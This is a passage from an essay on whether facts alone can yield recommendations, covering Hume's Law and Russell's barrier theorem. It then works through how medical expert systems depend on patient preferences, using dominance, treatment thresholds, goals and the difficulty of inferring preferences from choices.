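The sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" follows from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. If the sentence is normative, a normative conclusion has followed from a fact. If it is not normative, we can combine it with the premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is normative. Either way, non-normative premises entail a normative conclusion, so Hume's Law fails.

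It is hard to see how anyone could use this to find out what to do. A person who believes the "or" sentence only because tea-drinking is common will give it up on learning that tea-drinking is not common, and so will never reach the part about New Zealanders. According to Humberstone's *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), J. M. Shorter, an early critic of Prior, called such procedures "useless" and "futile". A medical program could likewise validly infer from a child's age that "either this child is under 8 or you ought to give tetracycline", but this would not help the doctor know what to prescribe.

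One way out is to put sentences that mix facts with "ought" in a third category, and to claim only that purely normative sentences never follow from facts. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell proved a barrier of roughly this kind in 2010. The philosopher Peter Vranas objected that it left out too much. Getting from a fact to an "ought" requires a premise such as "if tea-drinking is not common, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is a mixed sentence, so the barrier did not cover it. This gap would matter a great deal for expert systems, because most rules that go from a description of a patient to advice are also mixed sentences, such as "If the patient is under 8, the doctor ought not to give tetracycline".

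### Russell's barrier theorem

Russell accepted the objection and restated the law. *How to Prove Hume's Law* (Russell 2022) and her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) begin with a standard way of interpreting "ought" in logic. A model contains a set of possible worlds. One is the actual world, and at least one is ideal, which Russell calls "superb". "The doctor ought to give the drug" is true in the model if the doctor gives it in every ideal world. "The doctor may give the drug" is true if the doctor gives it in at least one.

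Russell calls a sentence *normative* if, in some model, we can turn it from true to false by changing which worlds count as ideal while keeping all the facts the same. All other sentences are *descriptive*. "The child is 6" is descriptive, since the child's age stays the same whatever we regard as ideal. The rule against giving tetracycline to children under 8 is normative, because in a model where the child is under 8, we can make the rule false by counting as ideal a world in which the doctor gives the drug. Mixed sentences therefore no longer need their own category.

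Her theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion would remain true whichever worlds were counted as ideal.

1. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and some change of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false.
2. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the change.
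3. The changed model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, which means that the premises do not entail it.

Prior's examples no longer break the law. The step from "tea-drinking is common" to the "or" sentence falls under the exception, because the fact about tea keeps that sentence true whatever the ideal worlds are like. The step to the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot has premises that are not descriptive when taken together. If tea-drinking is not common, the "or" sentence is true only if all New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, so a change of ideals can make it false.

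Some exceptions are less contrived. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", and George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this is a problem for Hume's Law. If a doctor cannot possibly give a drug, perhaps because it does not exist, then it is false that the doctor ought to give it. This inference goes from a factual premise to a normative conclusion. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on "Barriers to Implication"*, used a similar inference, from "A is necessary" to "A is obligatory", against Russell and Restall's earlier version of the barrier. Russell's later theorem allows for both inferences. If the doctor gives the drug in no possible world, then the doctor gives it in no ideal world, whichever worlds count as ideal.

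So evidence can rule out an action by showing that it is impossible. But on Russell's definitions, descriptive premises cannot entail that someone ought to do a thing if those premises leave it possible not to do it. If a consistent set of descriptive premises leaves it possible for the doctor to withhold the drug, we can count as ideal only worlds in which the doctor withholds it. The premises are still true, but "the doctor ought to give the drug" is now false. The reversal proof works similarly, but it varies the utilities instead of the ideals.

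For descriptive premises, the theorem's exception applies exactly when the entailment holds, which can make the theorem seem trivial. Humberstone quotes Russell's reply that Hume's Law was always a simple principle that people could grasp without mathematical training, so an easy proof counts in favour of her version. That seems fair, and the theorem also shows what the exceptions have in common. A normative conclusion that follows from facts alone must hold on every choice of ideals, so it cannot help anyone choose between ideals.

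Pigden argues that Russell's theorem gives no support to the claim, easily confused with Hume's Law, that value judgments merely express feelings and are neither true nor false. Russell uses the same method to prove that statements about the past do not entail statements about the future, again with exceptions, and nobody concludes from this that statements about the future are neither true nor false. The theorem is therefore compatible with moral realism, the view that some value judgments are true whatever anyone prefers.

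The comparison with the future also shows a limit to how far Hume's Law supports the argument about expert systems. Past cases don't entail that the next patient will recover, but they can make it very likely, and doctors rightly rely on them. MYCIN's laboratory results didn't entail that the organism was a streptococcus either. If evidence can support a prediction without entailing it, perhaps it can support a recommendation in the same way. The reversal proof is more useful here because it takes the predictions as given. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ can come from any method of reasoning, deductive or not, and the utilities are still undetermined. The proof doesn't rule out evidence about the utilities themselves, such as evidence of what a patient prefers.

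### Finding the ground wet and watering it

The reversal proof also assumes knowledge of what would happen if a particular person took an action. This knowledge is often hard to get, because observing what usually happens to people who take the action may not reveal it.

Pearl (1993), in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference between observing something and causing it with the example of wet ground during a drought. If you find the ground wet, you have learned something about the cause, and it may well have rained, but if you watered the ground yourself, its wetness is no evidence of rain. You should expect different things to follow in each case, even though the ground is equally wet, so Pearl uses two probabilities for the world, one given that you observe wet ground and another given that you make the ground wet.

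Confusing the two can be dangerous in medicine. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and doctors gave a certain drug mostly to the severe cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

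A program that learned only from the bottom row would find that patients on the drug recover less often, and might advise against it. That row accurately records what doctors would observe, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to give the drug, because the drug went mainly to people who were already more likely to die. If severity is the only relevant difference between those who got the drug and those who didn't, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. If all 200 patients got it, 77.5% would recover, compared with 65% if none did.

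Choosing the right row requires knowing that severity affects both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. A table of frequencies does not contain this causal knowledge, but it is still knowledge of fact. Researchers could test the drug's effect by assigning it to patients at random, and a good enough trial would lead doctors who had disagreed about the effect to accept the same figures. If the drug also damaged some patients' hearing, the trial could measure how many, but it could not determine how much hearing loss a patient should accept for a better chance of recovery.

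Pearl built causal knowledge into an account of what "ought" means in practical advice. He set aside moral duties and interpreted "you ought to do A if C" as a claim that, if you observe C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it. Evaluating such a claim with his method requires a graph of what causes what, and rankings of how surprising and how desirable each possible state of the world would be. The rankings use whole numbers in place of exact probabilities and utilities.

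In one of his examples, the advice is to take an umbrella if it is cloudy. Rain under a cloudy sky gets a surprise of 0, meaning it is a serious possibility. Being in the rain without an umbrella gets a desirability of -1, and everything else gets 0. Taking the umbrella removes the only bad possibility, so the advice holds. For someone who likes getting wet, we can change the -1 to +1, and the advice no longer follows, though the clouds and the chance of rain are the same.

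Without information about what a person can control, the same method also yields the advice that someone caught under a cloudy sky without an umbrella should stop the rain. Pearl calls this advice useless and attributes it to missing causal knowledge. Neither ranking includes the fact that people can't control the weather, so the builder has to add it to the causal part of the model.

New facts can also reverse advice when preferences stay the same. In another of Pearl's examples, a robot complains that it is too dark, and a second robot advises it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, and the second then advises pushing it down. Both robots assume at first that the switch is normal. Since the light is off although the switch is up, the switch must work the other way round, and presumably it will continue to. The preference for light over darkness stays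 constant throughout. In full, each piece of advice is a conditional recommendation that begins "if you want light". A robot developing photographs in the same room should leave the switch alone because it needs darkness.

Pearl remarks that an account of "ought" can perhaps do without explicit reference to desire, but not without knowledge of causes and of what observations make likely. This is reasonable for umbrellas and light switches, since nearly everyone wants to be dry and to see. But his own test for when an "ought" holds includes the ranking of desirability, and he relies on being free to choose that ranking. He writes that one can construct a counterexample to most of the general principles that logicians had proposed for "ought" by picking suitable beliefs, causes and utilities. The sure-thing principle is among the few that survive: if you ought to do A when C is true, and also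 when C is false, you ought to do A without checking C. A doctor could use it to skip a pointless test, but only after working out what to do for each possible result.

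## How much must a system know about preferences?

A system can't recommend an action without some preference among outcomes, but it rarely needs a complete set of utilities. Sometimes it needs only the patient's ranking of the outcomes, and in other cases a single comparison is enough to choose the action.

### When a ranking is enough

Suppose a patient can have one of three operations, each of which ends in death, lasting disability or full health. (The numbers are invented.)

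| Operation | Death | Disability | Health | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The patient ranks health above disability and disability above death. Operation A gives a better chance of survival than operation B, and also a better chance of full health. Decision theorists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. One action dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of the ranking, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Everyone who shares the ranking should choose the dominant action, however much worse they think death is than disability.

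To see why, give death a utility of 0, health a utility of 1, and disability a utility of $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Surviving in either state is worth at least $d$, and full health adds a further $1 - d$. The expected utility of an operation is therefore

$$EU = d \times P(\text{survival}) + (1 - d) \times P(\text{health})$$

Neither $d$ nor $1 - d$ can be negative, so an operation with better chances of both survival and health has the higher expected utility whatever $d$ is. Operation A's expected utility exceeds B's by $0.05d + 0.10(1 - d)$, which is never less than 0.05. With more outcomes, the formula has one term for each step up the ranking, and the same argument applies.

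The patient has not had to give any numbers, but the ranking is itself a preference, and some people consider certain disabilities worse than death. This does not affect the choice between A and B, because A leads to fewer deaths and fewer disabilities, so it is better for anyone who ranks health first. It would matter if B's chances of death, disability and health were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Both operations would then restore the same number of patients to health, but with B, 5 more in 100 would die instead of living with a disability. A patient who would rather die than live with that disability should choose B.

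Dominance also depends on a complete list of outcomes. If A required six months in bed and B did not, "health" would cover two different outcomes, and a patient who dreaded the six months might reasonably prefer B.

### Break-even values

Operation C gives the best chance of surviving and A gives the best chance of full health, so neither dominates the other. Their expected utilities are $0.80 + 0.15d$ for A and $0.60 + 0.38d$ for C. The two operations are equally good when $0.23d$ equals 0.20, which gives a *break-even value* of about 0.87 for $d$. C is better when $d$ is above this value.

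The system only needs to determine whether $d$ is above or below 0.87. It could ask the patient to imagine being disabled and to consider a treatment with an 87% chance of restoring full health and a 13% chance of killing them. The patient should have operation A if they would take the treatment and C if they would refuse it. Patients with a $d$ of 0.3 and 0.8 feel very differently about disability, but they get the same recommendation. The system can rule out B without asking about preferences, since A is better than B for every value of $d$.

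The two patients with a bacterial infection could have been much vaguer about their preferences too. Drug A's expected utility was 95, and drug B's was $85 + 0.15h$, where $h$ is the utility of three more weeks in hospital. The two drugs break even when $h$ is about 67. The first patient said 90, but 75 or 99 would also have led to drug B. A patient who hesitates between 65 and 70 could end up with the wrong drug, but wouldn't lose much. If the true figure is 70, choosing drug A lowers expected utility by half a point on a scale of 100.

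Researchers sometimes measure break-even values directly. *Different diseases, different needs* is a survey about lysosomal storage disorders, inherited diseases in which material that cells should break down builds up inside them. Patients or their representatives chose between gene therapy and the current standard of care, and the researchers varied the risk of the more beneficial treatment until the respondent switched. The switching point is the largest risk the respondent would accept for that benefit, and finding it doesn't require anyone to assign utilities.

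*Sensitivity analysis* means varying an input to see whether the recommendation changes. The builders of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, used it to test their system.

### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat before they know whether the patient has the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a break-even probability for this decision, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, which is their utility if treated minus their utility if not. Let $H$ be the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. If the patient has the disease with probability $p$, treatment gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $H$ with probability $1 - p$:

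$$EU(\text{treat}) - EU(\text{do not treat}) = pB - (1 - p)H$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

The right-hand side is the *treatment threshold*. To compute it, the system needs only the ratio of $B$ to $H$, rather than the four separate utilities for ill and healthy patients with and without treatment.

Suppose two patients have the same evidence of a disease, which gives each a 0.25 chance of having it. For the first, the benefit of treatment is 9 times the harm, so the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10, and the doctor should treat. The second minds the side effects much more, so the benefit is only 1.5 times the harm. This patient's threshold is 1/2.5, or 0.40, and the doctor should not treat.

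Thresholds also vary between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. But they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers a patient with a possible deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. He estimates that anticoagulants (drugs that reduce clotting) lower the risk of death from 10% to 2% in patients who have a clot, and cause fatal bleeding in 1% of those who don't. The benefit is 8 times the harm, so the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or about 11%. A doctor who knows only that the ratio of benefit to harm is between 5 and 15 can still place this threshold between about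 6% and 17%. The doctor should treat patients whose probability is above that range and not those below it, and needs a more precise ratio only for patients within it.

This calculation depends on preferences, even though both sides of it count deaths. Habbema chose to count only short-term deaths. A patient who also fears a disabling but nonfatal bleed has a different ratio.

Preferences also affect how much evidence to collect. Pauker and Kassirer added thresholds for testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In Habbema's example the test is venography, an X-ray of the veins, which he assumes is always right but kills 2 patients in 1,000. Testing is better than leaving the patient untreated when $8\% \times p$ exceeds 0.2%, so when $p$ is above 2.5%. It is better than treating at once when $1\% \times (1 - p)$ exceeds 0.2%, so when $p$ is below 80%. Outside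 that range, a doctor who shares Habbema's view of the harms should stop gathering evidence and act.

Djulbegovic and colleagues show how far the threshold for treatment can move when only the patient's values change. Their patients have already had a clot and must decide whether to keep taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, against 1.3% on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. They put the extra risk of bleeding at 4.8%. The drug is worth taking when $0.812M$ exceeds $0.048v$, where $M$ is the patient's risk of another clot without the drug and $v$ is how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

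| How the patient compares a bleed with a clot | $v$ | Take the drug if the risk of another clot is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 | 5.9% |
| Three-quarters as bad | 0.75 | 4.4% |
| Would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot | 0.045 | 0.3% |

Earlier research had found patients with each of these views, and the middle view was typical. For someone with a 3% risk of another clot, the first two views favour stopping the drug and the third favours continuing it.

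These thresholds apply to the risk of a future clot, not the probability of a diagnosis, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If "having the disease" means having another clot, and the benefit of treatment is also calculated from the 7.1% risk of another clot, the formula counts that risk twice and gives a threshold of 83%, which no doctor would follow. The formula works only if the utilities stay the same when the probability of disease changes, so the builder of a system has to define the disease in a way that meets this condition.

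The formula can also be used to infer a preference from a threshold. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a threshold of 0.10 implies that missing the disease is 9 times as harmful as intervening unnecessarily. A threshold of 0.25 implies that it is 3 times as harmful, and a threshold of 0.50 implies that the two errors are equally harmful. Anyone who sets a system to recommend treatment above 0.50 has in effect judged the errors equally harmful, perhaps without noticing. Decision curves, which compare classifiers over a range of thresholds, use the same relation.

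Medical guidelines sometimes recommend a drug for "high-risk" patients without giving a risk threshold. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this in the guidelines on preventing clots in hospital patients and compared several ways of choosing a threshold, using one model's predictions for 47,889 inpatients. A decision analysis that left out costs put the threshold at 0.3%, which made every patient high-risk. With costs included and each extra year of life in full health valued at \$100,000, the threshold was 1.0% and 30% of patients were high-risk. A survey of physicians produced a threshold of 5.4%, which fewer than 4% of patients reached.

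Another of their methods involved no stated preference. It set the threshold at 0.9%, the value that maximized the share of patients with clots whom the model flagged plus the share of patients without clots whom it didn't flag. This method still gives a percentage point of missed clots the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, and a patient or a hospital might want a different weighting.

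### Goals as compressed preferences

Many AI systems have goals instead of utilities. A planner, which works out a sequence of actions, may have the goal of delivering a part or moving a block. Wellman and Doyle (1991) argue in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that goals are a rough summary of preferences. If so, a system with goals still relies on preferences to recommend actions.

Wellman and Doyle define a goal by comparing outcomes that are otherwise the same. In their example, a hungry monkey has the goal of having bananas if having them is always at least as good as not having them when everything else is unchanged. This doesn't require every outcome with bananas to be better than every outcome without them. The monkey might prefer many outcomes without bananas to getting them after a very long wait or after slipping on a peel. Clancey's chain for tetracycline supports a goal in this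 sense, which is to keep a child's teeth unstained.

Even this modest definition excludes some things that people would call goals. If someone wants to wear a raincoat when it rains but not otherwise, neither wearing one nor going without one counts as a goal, because the better choice depends on the weather. Wellman and Doyle suggest stating the goal conditionally or replacing it with a more basic one, such as staying dry.

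A set of goals ranks some outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and the two are otherwise alike. Wellman and Doyle use stochastic dominance to extend this idea to uncertain outcomes. But if each of two plans achieves a goal that the other misses, the goals alone don't determine which plan is better. In the two-drug example, both patients want to recover promptly and to keep their hearing. Drug A does better on the first goal and drug B on the second. Although the patients have the same goals, they should take different drugs.

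Pursuing a goal can make things worse, because the action that achieves it may have other effects. Wellman and Doyle still think goals are useful, because a planner can stop searching once it finds a plan that meets them, whereas maximizing expected utility usually takes much more computation. To reduce computation this way, the system's builder leaves out how strongly the person prefers one thing to another.

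### What can a system recommend without numbers?

In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) tried to derive more advice from rankings. He considered "other things equal" a very strong condition that would rarely apply. His system ranks situations separately by how desirable and how normal they are. The statement "ideally B given A" means that B is true in the most desirable situations in which A is true. This allows exceptions. For example, a company may prefer to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not to a customer whose account is past due, unless that customer is important enough.

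In one of Boutilier's examples, a robot has to prepare an office before its owner arrives. The owner likes tea and a warm office when it rains, and coffee and a cool office when it doesn't. The sky is overcast, and overcast skies normally bring rain, so the robot assumes that it will rain, brings tea and turns up the thermostat. It makes this decision without using probabilities or utilities.

The rankings are less helpful when the robot has no idea what the weather will be. Suppose it has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The best outcome is a dry day without the umbrella, and the worst is a wet day without it. If the robot follows an optimistic rule, which picks the action with the best possible outcome, it leaves the umbrella at home. It takes the umbrella under the cautious rule that selected drug B for both patients, because that avoids the worst outcome. Somebody has to choose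 between the rules here too.

A more serious problem arises when an exception to what normally happens would be disastrous. Boutilier imagines someone who can save five minutes by running across a freeway instead of using a crosswalk. People who run across usually arrive safely, and his method chooses the action with the best result in the normal case, so it recommends running. Boutilier recognizes that this is bad advice if the five minutes are not worth the risk. To avoid giving it, the system would have to weigh how unlikely an accident is against how bad it would be, but separate rankings of likelihood and preference have no common scale. If being hit is a million times as bad as losing five minutes, running makes sense only when the chance of being hit is below about one in a million.

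Boutilier also worked out how much this kind of advice can cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that the normal assumptions are wrong, and $\Delta$ the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The recommended action then falls short of the best available one by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. If $\delta$ is the smallest difference between neighbouring levels of the ranking, the recommended action is sure to be at least as good as any action the method rejects when

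$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\delta \ge \varepsilon\Delta$$

The condition holds easily for tea and coffee, where the worst outcome is only a little worse than the best. On the freeway $\Delta$ is about a million times $\delta$, so even a chance of 1 in 100,000 is too high. A builder can therefore safely do without numbers when little is at stake and the assumptions are reliable, but needs at least rough estimates of $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to know that both are true.

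Pearl avoids the freeway problem by ranking surprise and desirability in whole numbers that can be weighed against each other. Boutilier objects that this requires more information from the user, who has to judge both on comparable scales.

### When the right action is obvious

Builders of expert systems might argue that a system needs no information about preferences when the right action is obvious, as with giving anticoagulants just after a first clot. Untreated patients are very likely to have another clot within three months, and the drugs greatly reduce that risk. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, rational patients will always choose treatment at this stage unless they have a clear reason not to, such as active bleeding.

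Treatment doesn't dominate here, since it causes some bleeds. The choice is obvious because the benefit is so large that patients choose treatment even if they disagree about how bad a bleed is. They do share a preference, since they all mind another clot enough to accept some risk of bleeding to prevent it.

After three to six months, however, the risk of another clot is much lower. The drug and the patients' preferences are the same, but patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot may now need different advice from those who consider a bleed and a clot equally bad. A program with only the rule "after a clot, give anticoagulants" would keep recommending the drug to all of them. If the builder had recorded the range of preferences the rule assumed, the program could compare each patient's risk with the corresponding range of thresholds, 0.3% to 5.9%, and ask about the patient's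 preferences only when the risk fell within it.

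## If preferences are facts about people, can a system infer them?

A patient's preferences are facts about her, like her blood group. If she would rather spend three weeks in hospital than run a 1 in 20 risk of losing some hearing, a system can gather evidence of that by asking her or by watching what she chooses. Evidence may therefore seem to be enough, because trials show what each drug does, the patient's answers show which result she prefers, and the recommendation follows from the two together.

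The reversal proof doesn't refute this objection, because evidence about the patient would determine the utilities that the proof allows to vary. Anyone who knows the chances and the music lover's utilities can work out that drug B has the higher expected utility for her, whatever their own view of hospitals.

The calculation shows that drug B best serves this patient's preferences. This claim rests on evidence, and a new trial or a more careful interview could overturn it. "Take drug B" is a recommendation, and the claim may not be enough to establish it.

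### From "if you want X" to "do A"

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called sentences such as "if you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" *technical norms*. He distinguished this norm from the factual statement it presupposes, that nobody will be able to live in the hut unless someone heats it. A person who wants the hut to stay empty can check that statement and agree with it.

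Conditional recommendations in medicine rest on facts in the same way. "If you want to keep your hearing, take drug B" is correct, but it covers only one of the things the patient wants. A fuller version is "if your utility for three more weeks in hospital is above about 67, drug B has the higher expected utility". This is true of both patients with the infection, although only one of them meets the condition. The 67 is calculated from trial results, and different results would change it.

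Once the system knows that a patient meets the condition, it could drop the "if" and simply recommend the action. Philosophers, who follow Kant in calling such conditional advice a *hypothetical imperative*, disagree about whether this is legitimate. Consider "if you want to drive home drunk without being caught, take the back roads". This may be accurate information about where the police are, but few people would conclude that a man who wants to do this ought to take the back roads, since he ought to leave the car.

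A common solution is to apply the "ought" to the whole conditional. The man ought either to take the back roads or to give up his plan, and the location of the police doesn't determine which. Another is to read the sentence as a claim about means that contains no real "ought". Either way, the fact that he wants to drive home isn't enough to turn the conditional into advice for him, because someone also has to endorse the aim.

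A patient who reads that drug B serves her preferences best will probably ask for it, because the preferences are hers, without noticing that she has moved from a fact about her preferences to a decision to act on them. But people sometimes have preferences they would rather not have. Suppose a system infers from ten years of purchases that a man strongly prefers smoking to not smoking, and recommends a cheaper brand. It may have described his behaviour correctly, but he may still be annoyed because he has been trying to stop. Evidence that he wishes he didn't want cigarettes would give the system a more accurate picture of him, but that wish is one more fact about what he wants. To act on it, the system has to give the wish more weight than the craving. That is a value judgment, even if most people would agree with it and he is the obvious person to make it.

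### When the adviser's job fixes the aim

On one reasonable view, evidence can settle this last step too, because an adviser's job determines whose aims count. A chess program can recommend a knight move without establishing that winning is worthwhile, because its job is to find moves that help the player win. Similarly, if a medical system's job is to advise patients according to their own preferences, then what it should recommend depends on facts about its job, the patient's preferences and the drugs' effects.

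This is a fair description of most advice. A pharmacist doesn't settle any question of ethics before suggesting a cough syrup. On this view, a builder may need to add only one general premise, that the system should serve the patient's preferences, and can leave the rest to evidence, including how bad hearing loss is for each patient.

The builder still needs that premise. Facts about a job establish what someone in the job is supposed to say, but they don't settle whether to act on it. A father trying to let his daughter win at chess has no reason to play the program's move, even though the program is right about the position. Jobs can also be vague about whose aims count. MYCIN's rule about saving gentamicin protected future patients but somewhat disadvantaged the present one, and a doctor has duties to both. An investigator could find out how hospitals usually resolve such conflicts, but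 a hospital reconsidering its policy would want to know whether the usual way is good.

### Two patients who always choose alike

Suppose the builder has adopted the premise, and the system must find out what the patient prefers. It could ask the patient, or it could look at the patient's past choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*, and the method usually assumes that people choose what serves them best.

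An invented third patient shows what can go wrong. She has the same infection as the first two and gives three more weeks in hospital a utility of 50. Since a friend went deaf after taking an antibiotic, she has treated every risk of hearing loss as five times its true size. Let $r$ be the true chance of hearing loss with drug A and $q$ the chance of a long hospital stay with drug B. On the scale from 0 to 100, the music lover expects to lose $100r$ with drug A and $10q$ with drug B. The third patient expects to lose $500r$ and $50q$.

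| | Utility of the hospital stay | Treats a 5% risk of hearing loss as | Chooses drug A when | Better drug at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music lover | 90 | 5% | $r$ is below $q/10$ | B |
| Third patient | 50 | 25% | $r$ is below $q/10$ | A |

The two patients make the same choice for every value of $r$ and $q$. (When $r$ is above 20%, the third patient treats hearing loss as certain, and both refuse drug A.) However many of these choices a system observes, it can't tell the patients apart, even though they need different advice. At the true chances, the third patient's utilities favour drug A, as the second patient's did, so an adviser who wanted to serve her preferences would correct her about the risk and suggest drug A. A system that assumed she reasons correctly would infer that her utility for the hospital stay is 90 and confidently recommend drug B.

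A sensible doctor would ask her how likely she thinks hearing loss is. She would say about 1 in 4, which would explain her choice. This works because the doctor assumes that patients mostly say what they believe and act on the beliefs they state. Those assumptions are usually sound, but they don't come from watching her choose between drugs.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

The problem is much more general than this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* is how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, with whatever mistakes the person tends to make. The observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both parts. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong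 and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because for any behaviour and any set of desires there is a planner, meaning a way of turning desires into actions, that connects them. The planner may simply ignore the desires and produce the behaviour anyway. This ambiguity is more serious than the familiar one in which doubling all of a person's utilities makes no difference to their choices. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the recommendation, but the reward functions that fit here include ones with opposite preferences.

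Scientists often face data that fit countless theories, and they choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work for preferences, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
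- The person wants only to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what they are doing, and always fails.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the absurd explanations is that description plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation of the third patient must also include her particular mistake, and a real person makes many mistakes, which vary in strength from one situation to another. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. They support this partly with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which behaviour is rational. If they are right, dividing behaviour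 into aims and mistakes requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

They do prove a related result about reversed preferences. The sensible explanation of the music lover's behaviour is that she wants to keep her hearing and chooses accordingly. The reversed explanation is that she wants to lose her hearing and always picks the option that serves this wish worst. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the reversed one adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't separate a preference from its opposite.

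The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation first. Penalizing slow programs doesn't fix the method either, because the explanation in which the person wants nothing runs about as fast as a description of the behaviour.

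Looking inside a person's head might help a system infer their preferences, but only if it knows what the parts it finds there represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he held them. If she stays in, she may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The engineer would still need to know that a variable labelled as an estimate really is one, and a brain doesn't even have labels.

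People nevertheless routinely infer each other's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond favoring simple explanations and that they have not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. They also describe their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought".

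That comparison seems only partly right. "Patients seldom long to be deaf" seems more like a background belief about people than a value judgment, since an observer can hold it without approving or disapproving of anything. But other assumptions do involve values. Suppose the third patient knows that the risk is 5%, and says that losing her hearing to a drug she chose would be far worse for her than losing it to an illness. Observers will disagree about whether this is a bias to correct or a preference to respect. To decide which part of her behaviour is a mistake, an observer needs a standard for choosing well.

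A builder can still infer preferences from choices, and the inferences will be good for many purposes. But the system needs assumptions about how people go wrong when they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the usual assumptions are that people choose perfectly or make only random errors. Under either assumption, the system would have missed the third patient's error, because it was the same every time.

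### Preferences formed during the advice

So far the patient has had a definite preference for the system to find, but people often don't have one. A standard example comes from work on qualitative decision theory, which tries to use the vague and general preferences people express in conversation. A man tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work, worried about his health and more nervous about investments than he used to be. The planner works out some scenarios, and the man dislikes all of them. When the planner asks why he chose 60, he can't find a good reason. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger than his reasons for leaving, and the planner mentions that many people who retire early are restless too. The man decides to do nothing for at least five years and to try to enjoy his job more.

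A system using his opening remark as evidence would have correctly inferred that he wanted to retire at 60. It could then have correctly calculated how much he needed to save each month to do so. But that recommendation would have been of little use to him, because he gave up that aim within ten minutes of discussion.

Facts partly explain why his preference changed. He had presumably hoped that retirement would cure his restlessness, and the planner's remark about other retirees gave him a reason to doubt it. If all such changes came from correcting factual beliefs, one could say that he had a deeper preference for a contented life all along and that the conversation uncovered it. But he also had to decide how much his salary mattered to him compared with his health, and there may have been no answer to that before he thought about it.

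Glenn Shafer, who developed a theory of evidence that generalizes probability, proposed a *constructive* decision theory for people in this position, which uses goals instead of utilities. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019), Shafer wrote it in the early 1980s, but it remained unpublished for decades. The theory is constructive in the sense that people partly create their preferences by deliberating about a decision, so they need not already have a complete set of utilities for an analyst to measure. A person adopts some goals, considers how well each action would achieve them, and may revise them. If this is right, a utility of 90 for three weeks in hospital may be more like a decision the patient made when asked than a measurement such as a blood pressure reading.

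Evidence about preferences is still useful. Once the patient has settled on 90, a system can use that fact. But the system's questions and their order may have influenced the figure, so the system can't treat it as a measurement of a preference she had before it asked.

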